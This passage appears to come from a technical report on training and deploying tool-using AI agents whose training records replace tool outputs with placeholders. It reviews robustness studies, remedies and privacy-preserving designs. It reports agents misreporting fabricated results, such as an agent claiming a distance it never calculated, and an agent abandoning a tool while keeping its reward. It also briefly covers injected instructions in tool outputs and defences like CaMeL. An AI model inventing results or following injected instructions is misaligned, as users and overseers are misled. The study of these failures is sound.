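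*AgentPerturb* allows a more systematic comparison. Its disturbances remove information, add irrelevant information or make information false, and each affects one of four parts of the agent's input: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the tool description. Ten recent models lost 22% of their score on average in one set of professional tasks and 26% in another, and the most harmful disturbance differed between the two. A developer can apply the same three changes to tool outputs, for example by deleting the delivery date, adding an unrelated order or altering the order number. An agent damaged by placeholders should differ from the base model more when tool outputs are disturbed than when the other four parts are.

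Subtle faults can do more harm than obvious ones. For one model, Xu and colleagues found that a false tool description lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. There were only 19 cases of each, but the difference is plausible because a missing tool is noticeable, while a false description causes no error message. The faulty record for order 4471 in the checking test also causes no error message. A developer who tests the agent only with time-outs and empty results will probably overestimate it.

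Disturbances raised the mean number of tokens in the same model's successful runs by 73% but barely changed the median, because a few runs became extremely long. The mean is therefore worth measuring as well as the median. If the tests reveal a similar tail in a placeholder agent, it makes sense to read the longest runs first.

### From symptom to likely cause

Most of the links in this table are inferences from how training works and from related experiments. The third column gives a comparison that would support each one.

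| Symptom | Likely cause | Supporting comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below the agent trained on real outputs, level with the base model | Training missed an improvement | The loss stays the same with longer placeholder training |
| Below the base model, while the agent trained on real outputs is not | Placeholder training eroded the skill | The loss grows with longer placeholder training |
| Both trained agents are below the base model | Fine-tuning or the trajectories themselves | A different training method on the same records |
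| Reads the delivery date correctly but refunds both orders in a pair | The agent learned the refund frequency from decisions with no visible reason | Retraining with those decisions excluded from the loss |
| Swap-test score recovers with new field names or a new introduction | A habit tied to the old names or introduction | The base model's score does not rise in the same way |
| Right date in messages, wrong amount in tool calls | Too little practice in copying values into calls | Pairs that change only the amount |
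| Handles normal records but not errors | Training records without readable errors, or fine-tuning in general | The same errors given to the agent trained on real outputs |
| `[AMOUNT_1]` in messages or calls | Placeholder strings counted towards the loss, perhaps always with the same number | Retraining with varied numbers |
| Plausible values that no output contains | Later turns that nobody repaired | A search of the training records for unsupported targets |
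| Long references that match the original outputs | Absorption from records where the value survived | A search of the training records for that value |
| Correct refunds after many repeated calls | A mismatch that generous limits hide | The same tasks under a tight limit |
| Large losses on misspelled requests as well | General damage to the model | The same requests without any tool call |

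## Adding real and disturbed outputs back into training

If an agent trained on placeholders fails the swap test, the developer can retrain it on data that restores some of the content the placeholders removed. There are four main ways to do this.

| Addition | What it should restore | What it readmits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outputs from a harmless source | Reading values and passing them on | Everything in that source |
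| Outputs in varied forms | Reading when layouts or names change | Nothing new, if the values are invented |
| Faults followed by a corrected action | Checking, and changing course | Error codes and wording, and any identifiers inside them |
| Reinforcement learning on working tools | Letting the output decide the next action | Values that the agent repeats in successful runs |

Harmless outputs could come from a test copy of the order system with invented customers, or from public data that the shop wouldn't mind the model memorising. The new outputs still need a loss mask.

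Varying the form of tool outputs in training probably helps only if every form contains information the agent can use. Varied layouts, field names and surrogate values should keep the agent from relying on any one of them. But mixing uninformative outputs, such as `[TOOL OUTPUT]`, `[DATE_1]` and empty schemas, could backfire by teaching the agent that outputs in general don't matter. With a single constant marker, it can associate ignoring outputs with that marker specifically. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a developer who keeps some placeholder records should probably keep them in one format.

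### Agents that ignored readable outputs

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the simplest remedy, adding only complete and correct outputs, would be enough. They built a sandbox of 12 tools that look up places in Beijing, measure distances and calculate ticket prices. They replaced the place names and phone numbers with random strings so that no model could answer from memory, but the outputs were otherwise complete.

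Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained in two ways on 6,050 samples, with tasks of one to six steps. One agent had supervised fine-tuning for 800 training steps, on records in which every tool call succeeded. The other had reinforcement learning for 280 training steps, with a reward that depended mostly on the final answer. Both were tested on 880 samples from a separate part of the database, first with normal tool outputs and then with altered ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last three rows are averages over three tools.

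| Tool output in the test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Slightly different format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Message naming a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Error message | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Empty result | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |

Both trained agents coped with the new format, a small change from `location: 116.35,40.22` to `location is 116.35,40.22`. The supervised agent did much worse when an output required a change of plan. In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it now required mode 3. The reinforcement-trained agent repeated the call with mode 3, while the supervised agent invented another meaning for the message and looked up a phone number. When the distance tool was unavailable and had no substitute, the supervised agent reported that it had calculated the distance as 10,343.2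 metres.

These percentages don't prove that training eroded a skill, because the supervised agent still beat the untrained model in every row, and the untrained model had few correct answers to lose. A separate adaptation score, which equals 1 if the agent changes course immediately after a failed call, is better evidence. After a message naming a replacement tool, the score averaged 0.90 for the untrained model, 0.21 for the supervised agent and 0.99 for the reinforcement-trained agent. After a plain error message, even the reinforcement-trained agent adapted less than the untrained model, averaging 0.37 against 0.57.

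Lv and colleagues hypothesise that the supervised agent learned open-loop behaviour because every output in its training records confirmed the call before it. The agent did not always behave this way. In one of their published examples, a supervised agent switches to the suggested tool as instructed.

The study didn't involve placeholders, so it can't show how an agent trained on them behaves. But it suggests that a developer who replaces placeholders with tidy, successful outputs could get an agent that reads ordinary orders correctly and ignores everything unusual.

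### Training on disturbed outputs

The same team then tried a remedy that they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They kept 70% of the clean data and made up the other 30% from three kinds of disturbed record:

- *Changed feedback:* a tool reports, for example, that another tool has replaced it, and the agent makes a corrected call.
- *Unrecoverable errors:* a necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the agent declines to answer.
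- *Changed names:* the tools have new names and reworded descriptions, but work as before.

They tested the agents on the hardest task of each type. In the first, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now forbids its usual use. In the second, the agent is redirected to another tool. In the third, the tools depend on one another in reverse order. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to undisturbed tasks, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of correct refusals after a fatal error.

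| Training data | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| 20% disturbed | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4 |
| 30% disturbed | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| 40% disturbed | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4 |
| 30%, changed feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| 30%, unrecoverable errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
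| 30%, changed names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Training on each kind of disturbance mostly fixed the corresponding failure. Changed feedback taught the agent to follow redirections, but it still answered after almost every fatal error. Training on unrecoverable errors taught it to stop after fatal errors, but not to follow redirections. Changed names helped most in the forbidden-tool and reversed-order tests, where the agent has to read the tool descriptions. Practice with time-outs therefore probably won't teach a refund agent to stop when the order system is down.

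Changed feedback alone gave a slightly better redirection result than the full mixture (−3.2 against −5.3), but it made up the whole 30% in that version, so the agent trained on more examples of it. The differences between 20%, 30% and 40% are also small, and training a second set of agents could easily change their order. It is safer to conclude that a substantial minority of disturbed records worked well in this sandbox.

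The redirection figures have two unexplained features. The detailed results for the agent trained on clean data show falls of 17 to 33 points, depending on the tool, rather than 45.3. The agent trained on 30% disturbed data also had a change of +26.5 at 200 steps. The team probably measured this from the clean-trained agent's baseline, since otherwise the agent did far better with redirections than without them. If so, −5.3 combines better handling of redirections with any change in the agent's ordinary skill. The main comparison doesn't give the retrained agents' accuracy on undisturbed tasks, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, they lost on those tasks.

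The test results may also overstate the remedy's benefit. Lv and colleagues generated the training disturbances without reference to the test variations, but both include the categories of redirection and fatal errors. An agent could learn to handle those two without becoming more attentive to outputs in general.

The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model in a small, synthetic sandbox, with short tasks that all draw on the same 12 tools. To see whether the failures depended on the synthetic tools, the team replaced the distance tool with a commercial driving-distance service and retrained the supervised and reinforcement-trained agents. The same patterns of failure appeared. The team didn't include the agents trained on disturbed data in this check, so it doesn't show whether the repair also works with a real service.

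### Writing the corrected actions

To make a disturbed record for the refund agent, the developer takes a successful run on the test copy, inserts a faulty output after a call, writes the right response, and continues the run if the task is still possible. For example, `get_order` could return a notice that `find_order` has replaced it, and the agent would call `find_order` with the same number. In a contradictory record, the output could give a delivery date of 6 March and a status of `in transit`, and the agent would ask a colleague to check the order before refunding anything.

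The loss should cover the correction but not any mistake that led to it, because the model could otherwise learn to make the mistake first. In *FaithEyes*, Wang and colleagues trained on runs with a faulty call followed by a good one, and computed the loss only on the last response. If the refund agent looks up order 4471 instead of 4417, the developer should exclude that call from the loss. A correct call that timed out can stay in the loss.

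More errors don't necessarily make better training data. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest and longest successful runs by one model on the same command-line tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors, against 2.7 for the shortest, but a 32-billion-parameter model scored 12.7% after training on the longest runs and 13.9% after training on the shortest. This is a reason not to rely on long, error-filled runs to teach an agent to recover. It isn't evidence against short, deliberate corrections, because the longer runs differed in other ways too and the test measured completed tasks.

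Runs in which the agent looks before it acts seem more useful for training. When Yang and colleagues selected runs with many actions that followed a look-up of the same file or folder, the trained model scored 14.6%, against 11.8% for runs with fewer such actions. Excluding the turns with look-up commands from the loss cut the score from 20.6% to 13.8%. Those were the agent's own turns, and excluding them also left the model much less to learn from, but excluding a smaller set of relevant look-ups still did more harm than excluding a random set of the same size. For the refund data, it makes sense to prefer runs in which the agent looks up an order before each decision about it.

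An agent that has learned to follow tool outputs can also follow bad ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on a set of multi-step questions with correct search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with results shuffled between questions. Redirections add another risk, because anyone who can write a delivery note could put an instruction in it. The disturbed records should therefore include genuine redirections from the tool itself, as well as examples where the agent ignores false instructions in free-text fields.

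### How many readable outputs are enough

No study found for this report measures what share of real outputs must be added back into training to repair an agent trained on placeholders. Two experiments study closely related questions, but neither gives a share that a developer could adopt.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, hid parts of users' replies rather than tool outputs. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each sentence of a simulated user's reply with `[inaudible]`, with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%, and then tested every agent at every level. When nothing was hidden in testing, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained at 0% completed 53.9% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, while agents trained at 20% and 40% completed 45.1% and 47.1%. The untrained model completed 46.7%, so hiding sentences seems to have prevented most of the improvement from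 training without eroding much of the agents' existing skill. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, the three trained agents were within two points of one another.

Bao and colleagues also rotated the three levels, so that a third of the training samples had no hidden sentences. This brought no reliable benefit. On ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 9 to 11 points lower with fully audible users when trained on the mixture or on a gradual schedule than when trained without hidden sentences. The gradual schedule increased the share of hidden sentences over time, whereas a repair would presumably end with readable text. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. The result is weak evidence about tool outputs, but it makes a one-third share of clean examples look less safe.

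The other experiment added more realistic data in stages. In *6GAgentGym*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to manage simulated mobile networks.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Pre-recorded outputs that didn't reflect earlier actions | 37.0% |
| Outputs that did reflect them | 41.8% |
| The same, plus recovery from errors | 43.1% |
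| The same, plus data from a full network simulator | 45.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 50.1% |

The full set had 53,000 trajectories. About 38% of them included recovery from an error, and just under 6% came from the network simulator, whose data Chen and colleagues call real. They never varied these shares, and some of each gain could come from having more data. The order of the additions may also matter. The small gain from adding 3,000 simulator records is encouraging, but the set was already readable before they were added.

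Simple arithmetic explains why the share might matter. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the shop's records have readable dates, and 70% of orders end in a refund, as before. A model that ignores outputs has a loss of 0.88 bits on each decision. A model that reads the dates where it can has that loss only on the remaining $1-r$, so reading saves it

$$0.88 - 0.88(1-r) = 0.88\,r$$

bits per decision. At 6% the saving is 0.05 bits, and at 60% it is 0.53. Any share above zero rewards reading, so the formula gives no minimum, but a small saving is a weak incentive and the model may get it by memorising the few readable records.

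The developer can do better by excluding the unsupported decisions from the loss. Every decision left in the loss then comes with dates the model can read. If half of those orders are late, guessing without reading the dates gives a loss of one bit per decision, and reading them eliminates that loss.

Repeating a small readable set to increase its share is risky. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes a test in which oversampling tool-use trajectories improved mathematics but damaged coding and tool use. Its developers kept each trajectory at its normal frequency. The shop can easily generate new orders on the test copy, so it has little reason to repeat old ones.

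### Reinforcement learning on working tools

Unlike supervised training on successful records, reinforcement learning can withhold the reward when an agent ignores a late delivery date. Lv and colleagues' comparison shows that reinforcement learning helps an agent follow explicit redirections, but they started from the original model, not from a damaged agent.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of training in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. Their model first imitated a stronger model that tried out its tools and corrected its own mistakes, then practised with working tools under reinforcement learning. On film-database questions unlike the training tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% before training, 65% after supervised training on successful records and 86% after the full method. Qwen3-8B's scores were 79%, 70% and 82%. The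 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the reinforcement learning, but it is further evidence that imitating successful runs can make a model worse with unfamiliar tools.

Reinforcement learning may fail if the damage is severe. GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group:

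$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ its spread and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If an agent refunds every order, all its attempts succeed when the order is late and all fail when it is on time. $A_i$ is zero in both cases, so the agent learns nothing from these attempts.

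If the agent refunds 99% of orders, eight attempts at an order that arrived on time will all end in refunds 92% of the time ($0.99^8$). If it refunds 70%, that falls to 6%. A developer should therefore start with supervised training on readable records and continue until the agent declines at least some refunds.

The reward also has to depend on whether the agent reads the tool outputs. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent for questions about images that abandoned its zoom tool during reinforcement learning and still scored about 59%, one point above an agent that never had the tool. A refund agent could likewise earn 70% of the reward by refunding every order, unless the developer balances late and on-time orders. The reward must also count an honest refusal as a success when the order system is down. Lv and colleagues designed their reward on the assumption that every task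 had an answer, and in one run their agent noticed that the distance tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres.

"Live tools" should mean the working test copy here, because an agent practising on the real system would pay out real refunds and bring customers' data back into training. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual mask over tool results, but a mask doesn't cover a name or amount that the agent repeats in a successful run. If every run uses newly invented customers and random amounts, the agent has nothing worth memorising.

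### A mixing plan and a stopping test

If the test copy can reproduce every kind of request the shop receives, the best plan is to drop the placeholder records. They are worth keeping only if real customers ask for things the developer wouldn't think to invent. For a shop with such customers, a reasonable first mixture of 10,000 records would be as follows.

| Records | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
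| Real requests with placeholder outputs | 4,000 | One format with varied numbers; unsupported decisions excluded from the loss |
| Normal runs on the test copy | 3,000 | Half of the orders late, half on time; varied layouts and dates |
| Recoverable faults and contradictions | 1,000 | Loss on the corrected action |
| Faults with no solution | 1,000 | The agent explains the problem and issues no refund |
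| Renamed tools and fields | 1,000 | The agent follows the current descriptions |

The 30% share for disturbed records comes from Lv and colleagues. The equal split between the three kinds and the 40% share for placeholder records are guesses that need checking with the stopping test.

The developer should train a fresh copy of the original model on this mixture. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes a similar approach. The model's developers used a preliminary model to find which decisions tended to go wrong, generated corrected examples of them, and then trained the final model from the pretrained version. The refund agent's developer can likewise use the failed agent to find which faults need the most examples.

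Testing should begin early, because Lv and colleagues' clean-trained agent already had a fall of 48.2 points on redirections after 200 steps. The procedure could be:

1. Save the model every 200 steps and run it on 200 swap-test pairs, 100 cases of each fault and 100 normal records.
2. Stop when two saved versions in a row get at least 180 pairs right, issue no refund on a faulty output and raise no more false alarms than the base model. Their accuracy on normal orders must also stay within 3 points of an agent trained only on the normal runs.
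3. Test the later version once more on new orders, including a kind of fault that the training data left out. This guards against choosing a version that was merely lucky, or one that has learned only the faults in its lessons.
4. If no version passes within three passes over the data, replace 2,000 placeholder records with new runs on the test copy and train again. This raises the share of readable records from 60% to 80%, and a second replacement raises it to 100%.

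Each mixture needs at least three training runs. Recording the swap-test score for every share would provide a measurement nobody has published. If the agent still fails at a 100% share, placeholders can't be the cause. The developer should then check the corrected actions for mistakes and try reinforcement learning on the test copy before letting the agent issue refunds.

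## Using placeholders at deployment as well

Retraining on readable outputs makes the training data more like what the agent sees in use. The developer can instead keep the placeholder records and give the deployed agent placeholders too. A program between the model and its tools then stores the real values, inserts them into the agent's calls, and replaces them with placeholders in the results.

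Using placeholders at deployment keeps the agent in the conditions it trained for. It isn't needed to stop the model from absorbing the values, because reading a customer's name while working doesn't change the weights. If the model runs on another company's servers, hiding the values also keeps customer data within the business, and much of the recent work on this design comes from privacy research.

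### The refund with values filled in by a program

Suppose the shop's agent has trained on numbered placeholders, and a customer asks for a refund on order 4417 if it was late.

| Step | What the model writes or reads | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | Writes `get_order(4417)` | Runs the call and stores the real values |
| Result | Reads `customer: [NAME_1], promised: [DATE_1], delivered: [DATE_2], amount: [AMOUNT_1]` | |
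| Comparison | Writes `is_after([DATE_2], [DATE_1])` and reads `true` | Compares 6 March with 2 March |
| Refund | Writes `issue_refund(amount=[AMOUNT_1])` | Sends 84.50 and stores R-9031 as `[REF_1]` |
| Message | Writes that it has refunded `[AMOUNT_1]` under reference `[REF_1]` | Restores both values before the customer sees them |

Ordinary code checks whether the order was late, and the model decides what to do about it. The program could also add a `delivered_after_promised` field to every `get_order` result, which would save a call. The agent would then see the field in deployment as well as in training, so adding it would cause no mismatch between the two.

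The training records must also include the result of the comparison, or the agent will still learn only how often refunds occur. Code can compute `true` or `false` from the original dates before the developer discards them, and this value then explains every refund and refusal.

The model is now correct to write a placeholder in a message to the customer, as long as the program issued that placeholder. The program should reject any placeholder that the model invented or that is the wrong type for the argument.

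### Chain-of-Abstraction

Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, trained models to write a whole chain of reasoning with placeholders for results, such as "[20 + 35 = y1]" followed by "[90 - y1 = y2]". Tools then filled in the placeholders.

A 70-billion-parameter LLaMa model produced the training data by rewriting existing worked answers, using the same placeholder wherever the same intermediate result appeared. The tools were then run on each rewritten answer, and only those that gave valid results were kept. About 76.6% of the maths answers passed, but only 15.9% of the answers to questions about Wikipedia articles did. Those questions needed a search engine and a program that extracts names from text.

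The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2-Chat. GSM8K and MAWPS are sets of school maths problems, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Toolformer and FireAct are earlier methods in which the model waits for each tool result before it continues.

| Method | GSM8K | MAWPS | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 24.0 | 76.3 | 18.5 |
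| Fine-tuning on ordinary worked answers | 35.4 | 73.4 | 22.8 |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned on the same subject | 36.0 | 74.4 | 23.9 |
| FireAct | | | 26.2 |
| Slots filled by a second model | 35.0 | 77.4 | |
| Slots filled by tools | 38.3 | 82.1 | 28.2 |

On GSM8K, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning vanished when a second model, rather than a program, solved the equations, so it probably came from exact arithmetic. On MAWPS, which was not in the training data, four points of the advantage remained, so planning with slots seems to have helped the models with unfamiliar problems. Human raters also found reasoning errors in 60.4% of 200 GSM8K answers written with slots, compared with 67.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

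The comparison with FireAct is more relevant to agents. FireAct was given real search results both in training and at deployment, while the slot-writing model was given them at neither stage and still scored two points higher. The two models also learned from different data, and FireAct's came from GPT-4, so the result shows only that a planner can do without readable results on this kind of question. However, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a second model to read the chain with the results filled in and write the final answer.

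The scores are mostly of historical interest, since the models are weak by current standards. The method was about 1.4 times as fast as the other tool-using methods, because the model didn't wait for each tool result.

### Plans written before any result arrives

A year earlier, *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to write a complete plan with markers such as `#E1` for results it had not yet seen. A program ran the tools and filled in the markers, and another model call, the solver, read the plan and all the results. On HotpotQA, this method answered 42.4% of questions correctly, using about 2,000 tokens per question. ReAct, the usual method, in which the model reads each result before choosing the next step, answered 40.8% correctly, using about 9,800.

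They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter planner on about 2,000 of GPT-3.5's plans, none of which contained a tool response. Accuracy on three question-answering sets was similar when this planner wrote the plans instead of GPT-3.5. A small model can evidently learn to plan tool calls without seeing their results, if another component reads the results later.

When Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's remaining accuracy as robustness. That may be right for trivia questions, since the solver can presumably fall back on what it learned in training, but a refund agent that completes its plan after a failed look-up is dangerous.

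The weakness of such a plan is that results can fill in arguments but can't change which actions follow. If $P$ is the planner and $x$ the request, then

$$(a_1, \dots, a_n) = P(x)$$

whatever the tools return. A plan for "refund this order if it was late" either contains `issue_refund` or doesn't, so at this shop it can do no better than an agent that refunds every order. Xu and colleagues give an example from a household game, in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. A planner that can't see where the vase is has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet. They also describe plans that failed because the planner expected a person's age on a Wikipedia page that didn't give it.

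The obvious remedy is to put the condition in the plan:

```
order = get_order(4417)
if is_after(order.delivered, order.promised):
    issue_refund(4417, order.amount)
else:
    tell_user("The order arrived on time.")
```

CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, uses plans of this kind. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the model writes its plan in a restricted subset of Python, while a separate layer checks where each piece of data came from before a tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such agents, includes a planner that writes its code before it handles any data. When the code needs information from a text, such as the recipient named in an email, it makes a quarantined model call to read the text separately from the planner.

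A refund agent could use a quarantined call to ask whether a delivery note gives a medical reason for extending the return period, and accept only yes or no. The original base model could answer, since it has never trained on placeholders and so has lost none of its ability to read real outputs. But the plan still covers only the branches that its author foresaw.

### A second model that reads each result

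If the planner can't foresee the branches, it has to learn something about each result before it continues. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to Chain-of-Abstraction at run time. A large cloud model, Gemini 3 Flash, plans with typed placeholders. It might write `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)`, and a program on the user's device restores the two amounts before the tool runs. A 4-billion-parameter model on the device then reads the real result, judges whether the step worked and writes a short summary. The device replaces the sensitive values in that summary before sending it to the cloud.

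Yuan and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench under increasingly strict privacy settings. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Hidden from the cloud model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| Private content that occurs only in tool records | 87.7 | 79.3 |
| Also names, emails, dates and similar identifiers | 69.3 | 64.7 |
| Also product names and other open-ended categories | 58.5 | 64.0 |

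The first restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, but the strictest setting lowered it by about 31 points in retail and 21 in airline. Yuan and colleagues' description of accuracy as stable across the settings fits one version of the system on 20 general-assistant tasks, but clearly not these retail and airline results.

A second reader still seems much better than none. In retail, Gemini 3 Flash working alone completed 28.4% of tasks at the strictest setting when a standard pattern-matching tool hid the values. But it completed only 59.6% with nothing hidden, and the tool also removed text that the tasks needed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reader's contribution.

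Neither of Yuan and colleagues' models was trained on placeholders. An agent that was might lose less performance, but nobody appears to have measured this. It could also lose more when the program fails to replace a value. At the strictest retail setting, 16.2% of the private items in users' requests still reached the cloud, and each of these would bring back the mismatch between training and deployment for an agent trained only on placeholders. The risk is smaller for the named fields of a `get_order` result than for free text.

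Surrogate values are often the better choice for training records, but at deployment they suit only values that the agent passes on unchanged. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a balance of 1,234 and rent of 1,000. If the program shows the cloud model 1,500 and 980 instead, the model does the subtraction itself and answers 520. The right answer is 234, and the program can't correct the error because it has no entry for 520. With the placeholders `BALANCE` and `RENT`, the model has to call the tool.

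The model also needs a tool for everything it would otherwise work out from the value itself. Yuan and colleagues give the example of travel planning, where an agent can't use what it knows about a destination if the destination is hidden and it has no map or flight search.

### Disclosing what a hidden person did

Placeholders hide a person's identity better than they hide what happened to that person. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested a 32-billion-parameter model as an agent on 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of agent records that contain secrets. The agent had to write the final action, such as a message. A judge model then rated the action's helpfulness from 0 to 3 and checked whether it revealed a secret.

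| What the agent received | Tasks with a leaked secret | Helpfulness | Exact identifiers in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.0% | 2.42 | 13.7% |
| Typed placeholders, standard detector (Presidio) | 36.5% | 2.25 | 2.8% |
| Typed placeholders, detector trained for the purpose | 29.0% | 2.21 | 3.1% |
| Invented values | 28.5% | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Typed placeholders lowered helpfulness by about 0.2 points and removed most of the exact identifiers. Leaks of secrets fell much less, because an agent that reads `<PERSON_1>` can still report what that person did. The better detector reduced leaks by nine points, but this reduction didn't remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter agent, the same detector reduced leaks by 18.5 points, which did remain significant. The judge agreed only moderately with two human readers, so both leak rates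 are rough.

The small loss of helpfulness doesn't contradict the large losses in *PAAC*. In PrivacyLens, the agent writes one last action from a record whose remaining text it can read, while in τ²-bench it has to make a series of exact calls and leave a database in the correct state.

The program that restores values can make a disclosure worse. Suppose a delivery note says that the customer was in hospital, and the agent writes to the courier that `[NAME_1]` was in hospital. If the program restores every placeholder in outgoing text, the courier learns that the customer was Anna Lindqvist. The program should therefore choose which values to restore based on the recipient. It should restore the amount for the payment system and the reference for the customer, but no name for the courier. The note needs separate treatment, because a rule about names won't remove the mention of the hospital.

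When the program restores values also affects how many the agent can read. Ma and colleagues found that 51.0% of protected values were readable in the agent's context if the program restored them during planning, but only 1.6% if it waited until the final authorised step. Waiting did not measurably change helpfulness, which was 2.15 with early restoration and 2.26 with late.

### Old outputs replaced by a short note

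Many deployed agents already see placeholders. During a long run, tool outputs fill most of the model's context, so developers replace the older ones with a note to save money.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. They kept all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls but replaced each tool output older than the last ten turns with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity."

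| Model | Tasks solved, all outputs kept | Tasks solved, old outputs masked | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 17.0% | 15.0% | $1.12 to $0.55 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with extended reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | $0.51 to $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 53.4% | 54.8% | $1.29 to $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | $0.41 to $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | $0.56 to $0.24 |

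Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five. The only statistically significant change in tasks solved was a four-point drop for Gemini with extended reasoning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, examined when masking hurts. Their agents searched for answers over up to 500 turns. Their setup masked all outputs except error messages and those from the last five turns, and the agent could reopen any page it had already found. Masking error messages as well raised the share of failed attempts to open a page from 18.6% to 22.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 20.4% to 24.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

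Masking helped most when a model with middling scores used a good search engine. Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters improved from 62.9% to 74.6% on one benchmark. With a weak search engine, the gains were mostly around six points. The gains largely disappeared for models that already scored highly, and Tongyi-DeepResearch, the best of them without masking, lost 1.1 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, but gained 8 on another set where it had started lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that a strong model can already ignore irrelevant pages, so masking mainly removes evidence it would have used and makes it search again.

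In both experiments, every output stayed readable for five or ten turns, long enough for the agent to act on it and write down what mattered, so neither shows that an agent can work without seeing outputs at all. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the models gave 53.7% of their attention to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to tool outputs, mostly recent ones. They relied largely on what they had written about results they had read, and an agent that only receives placeholders has no results to write about. The refund takes three agent turns, so a window of five or ten turns would not have hidden any of its outputs.

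A developer who replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder at deployment should use a different placeholder for outputs that are hidden throughout training. Otherwise the same placeholder would stand for both outputs the agent has already read and outputs it never gets to see, and the agent might carry its habit of acting without reading from training into deployment.

### Tasks that suit this design

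Whether placeholders will work at deployment depends mostly on whether the developer can specify in advance what information the model needs to choose each next action. If so, code can work out that information from the real output and pass it to the model.

| Task | What has to read the output | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order in full | Nothing, since the amount passes straight through | Good |
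| Refund late orders, with amounts above 100 going to a manager | Code that compares dates and amounts | Good, if the training records include the comparisons |
| Act on a complaint or delivery note | A second model that chooses from a fixed list of answers | Fair, with a check on what the agent discloses |
| Plan a journey to a hidden destination without a map or flight search | The planner, from its own knowledge of the place | Poor |
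| Find a software fault or research an open question | The agent itself, at nearly every step | Poor |

The last row applies to agents whose outputs are completely hidden. A coding agent can work with placeholders for passwords and private paths if the placeholders keep the parts that later commands need, as in Xia and Park's experiment, because the rest of the output stays readable.

For tasks near the top of the table, this design is probably safer than relying on a placeholder-trained agent to read real dates correctly, because the shop can test a date comparison exhaustively. The developer should still run the swap test on the whole system, including the program and any second model.

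As in the training records, status codes and the wording of error messages should stay readable. The program should also give each order its own placeholder and use it in both the request and the results. If the customer asks about `[ORDER_1]` and the tool returns the record for `[ORDER_2]`, the agent can see that it has the wrong order without seeing either real order number.
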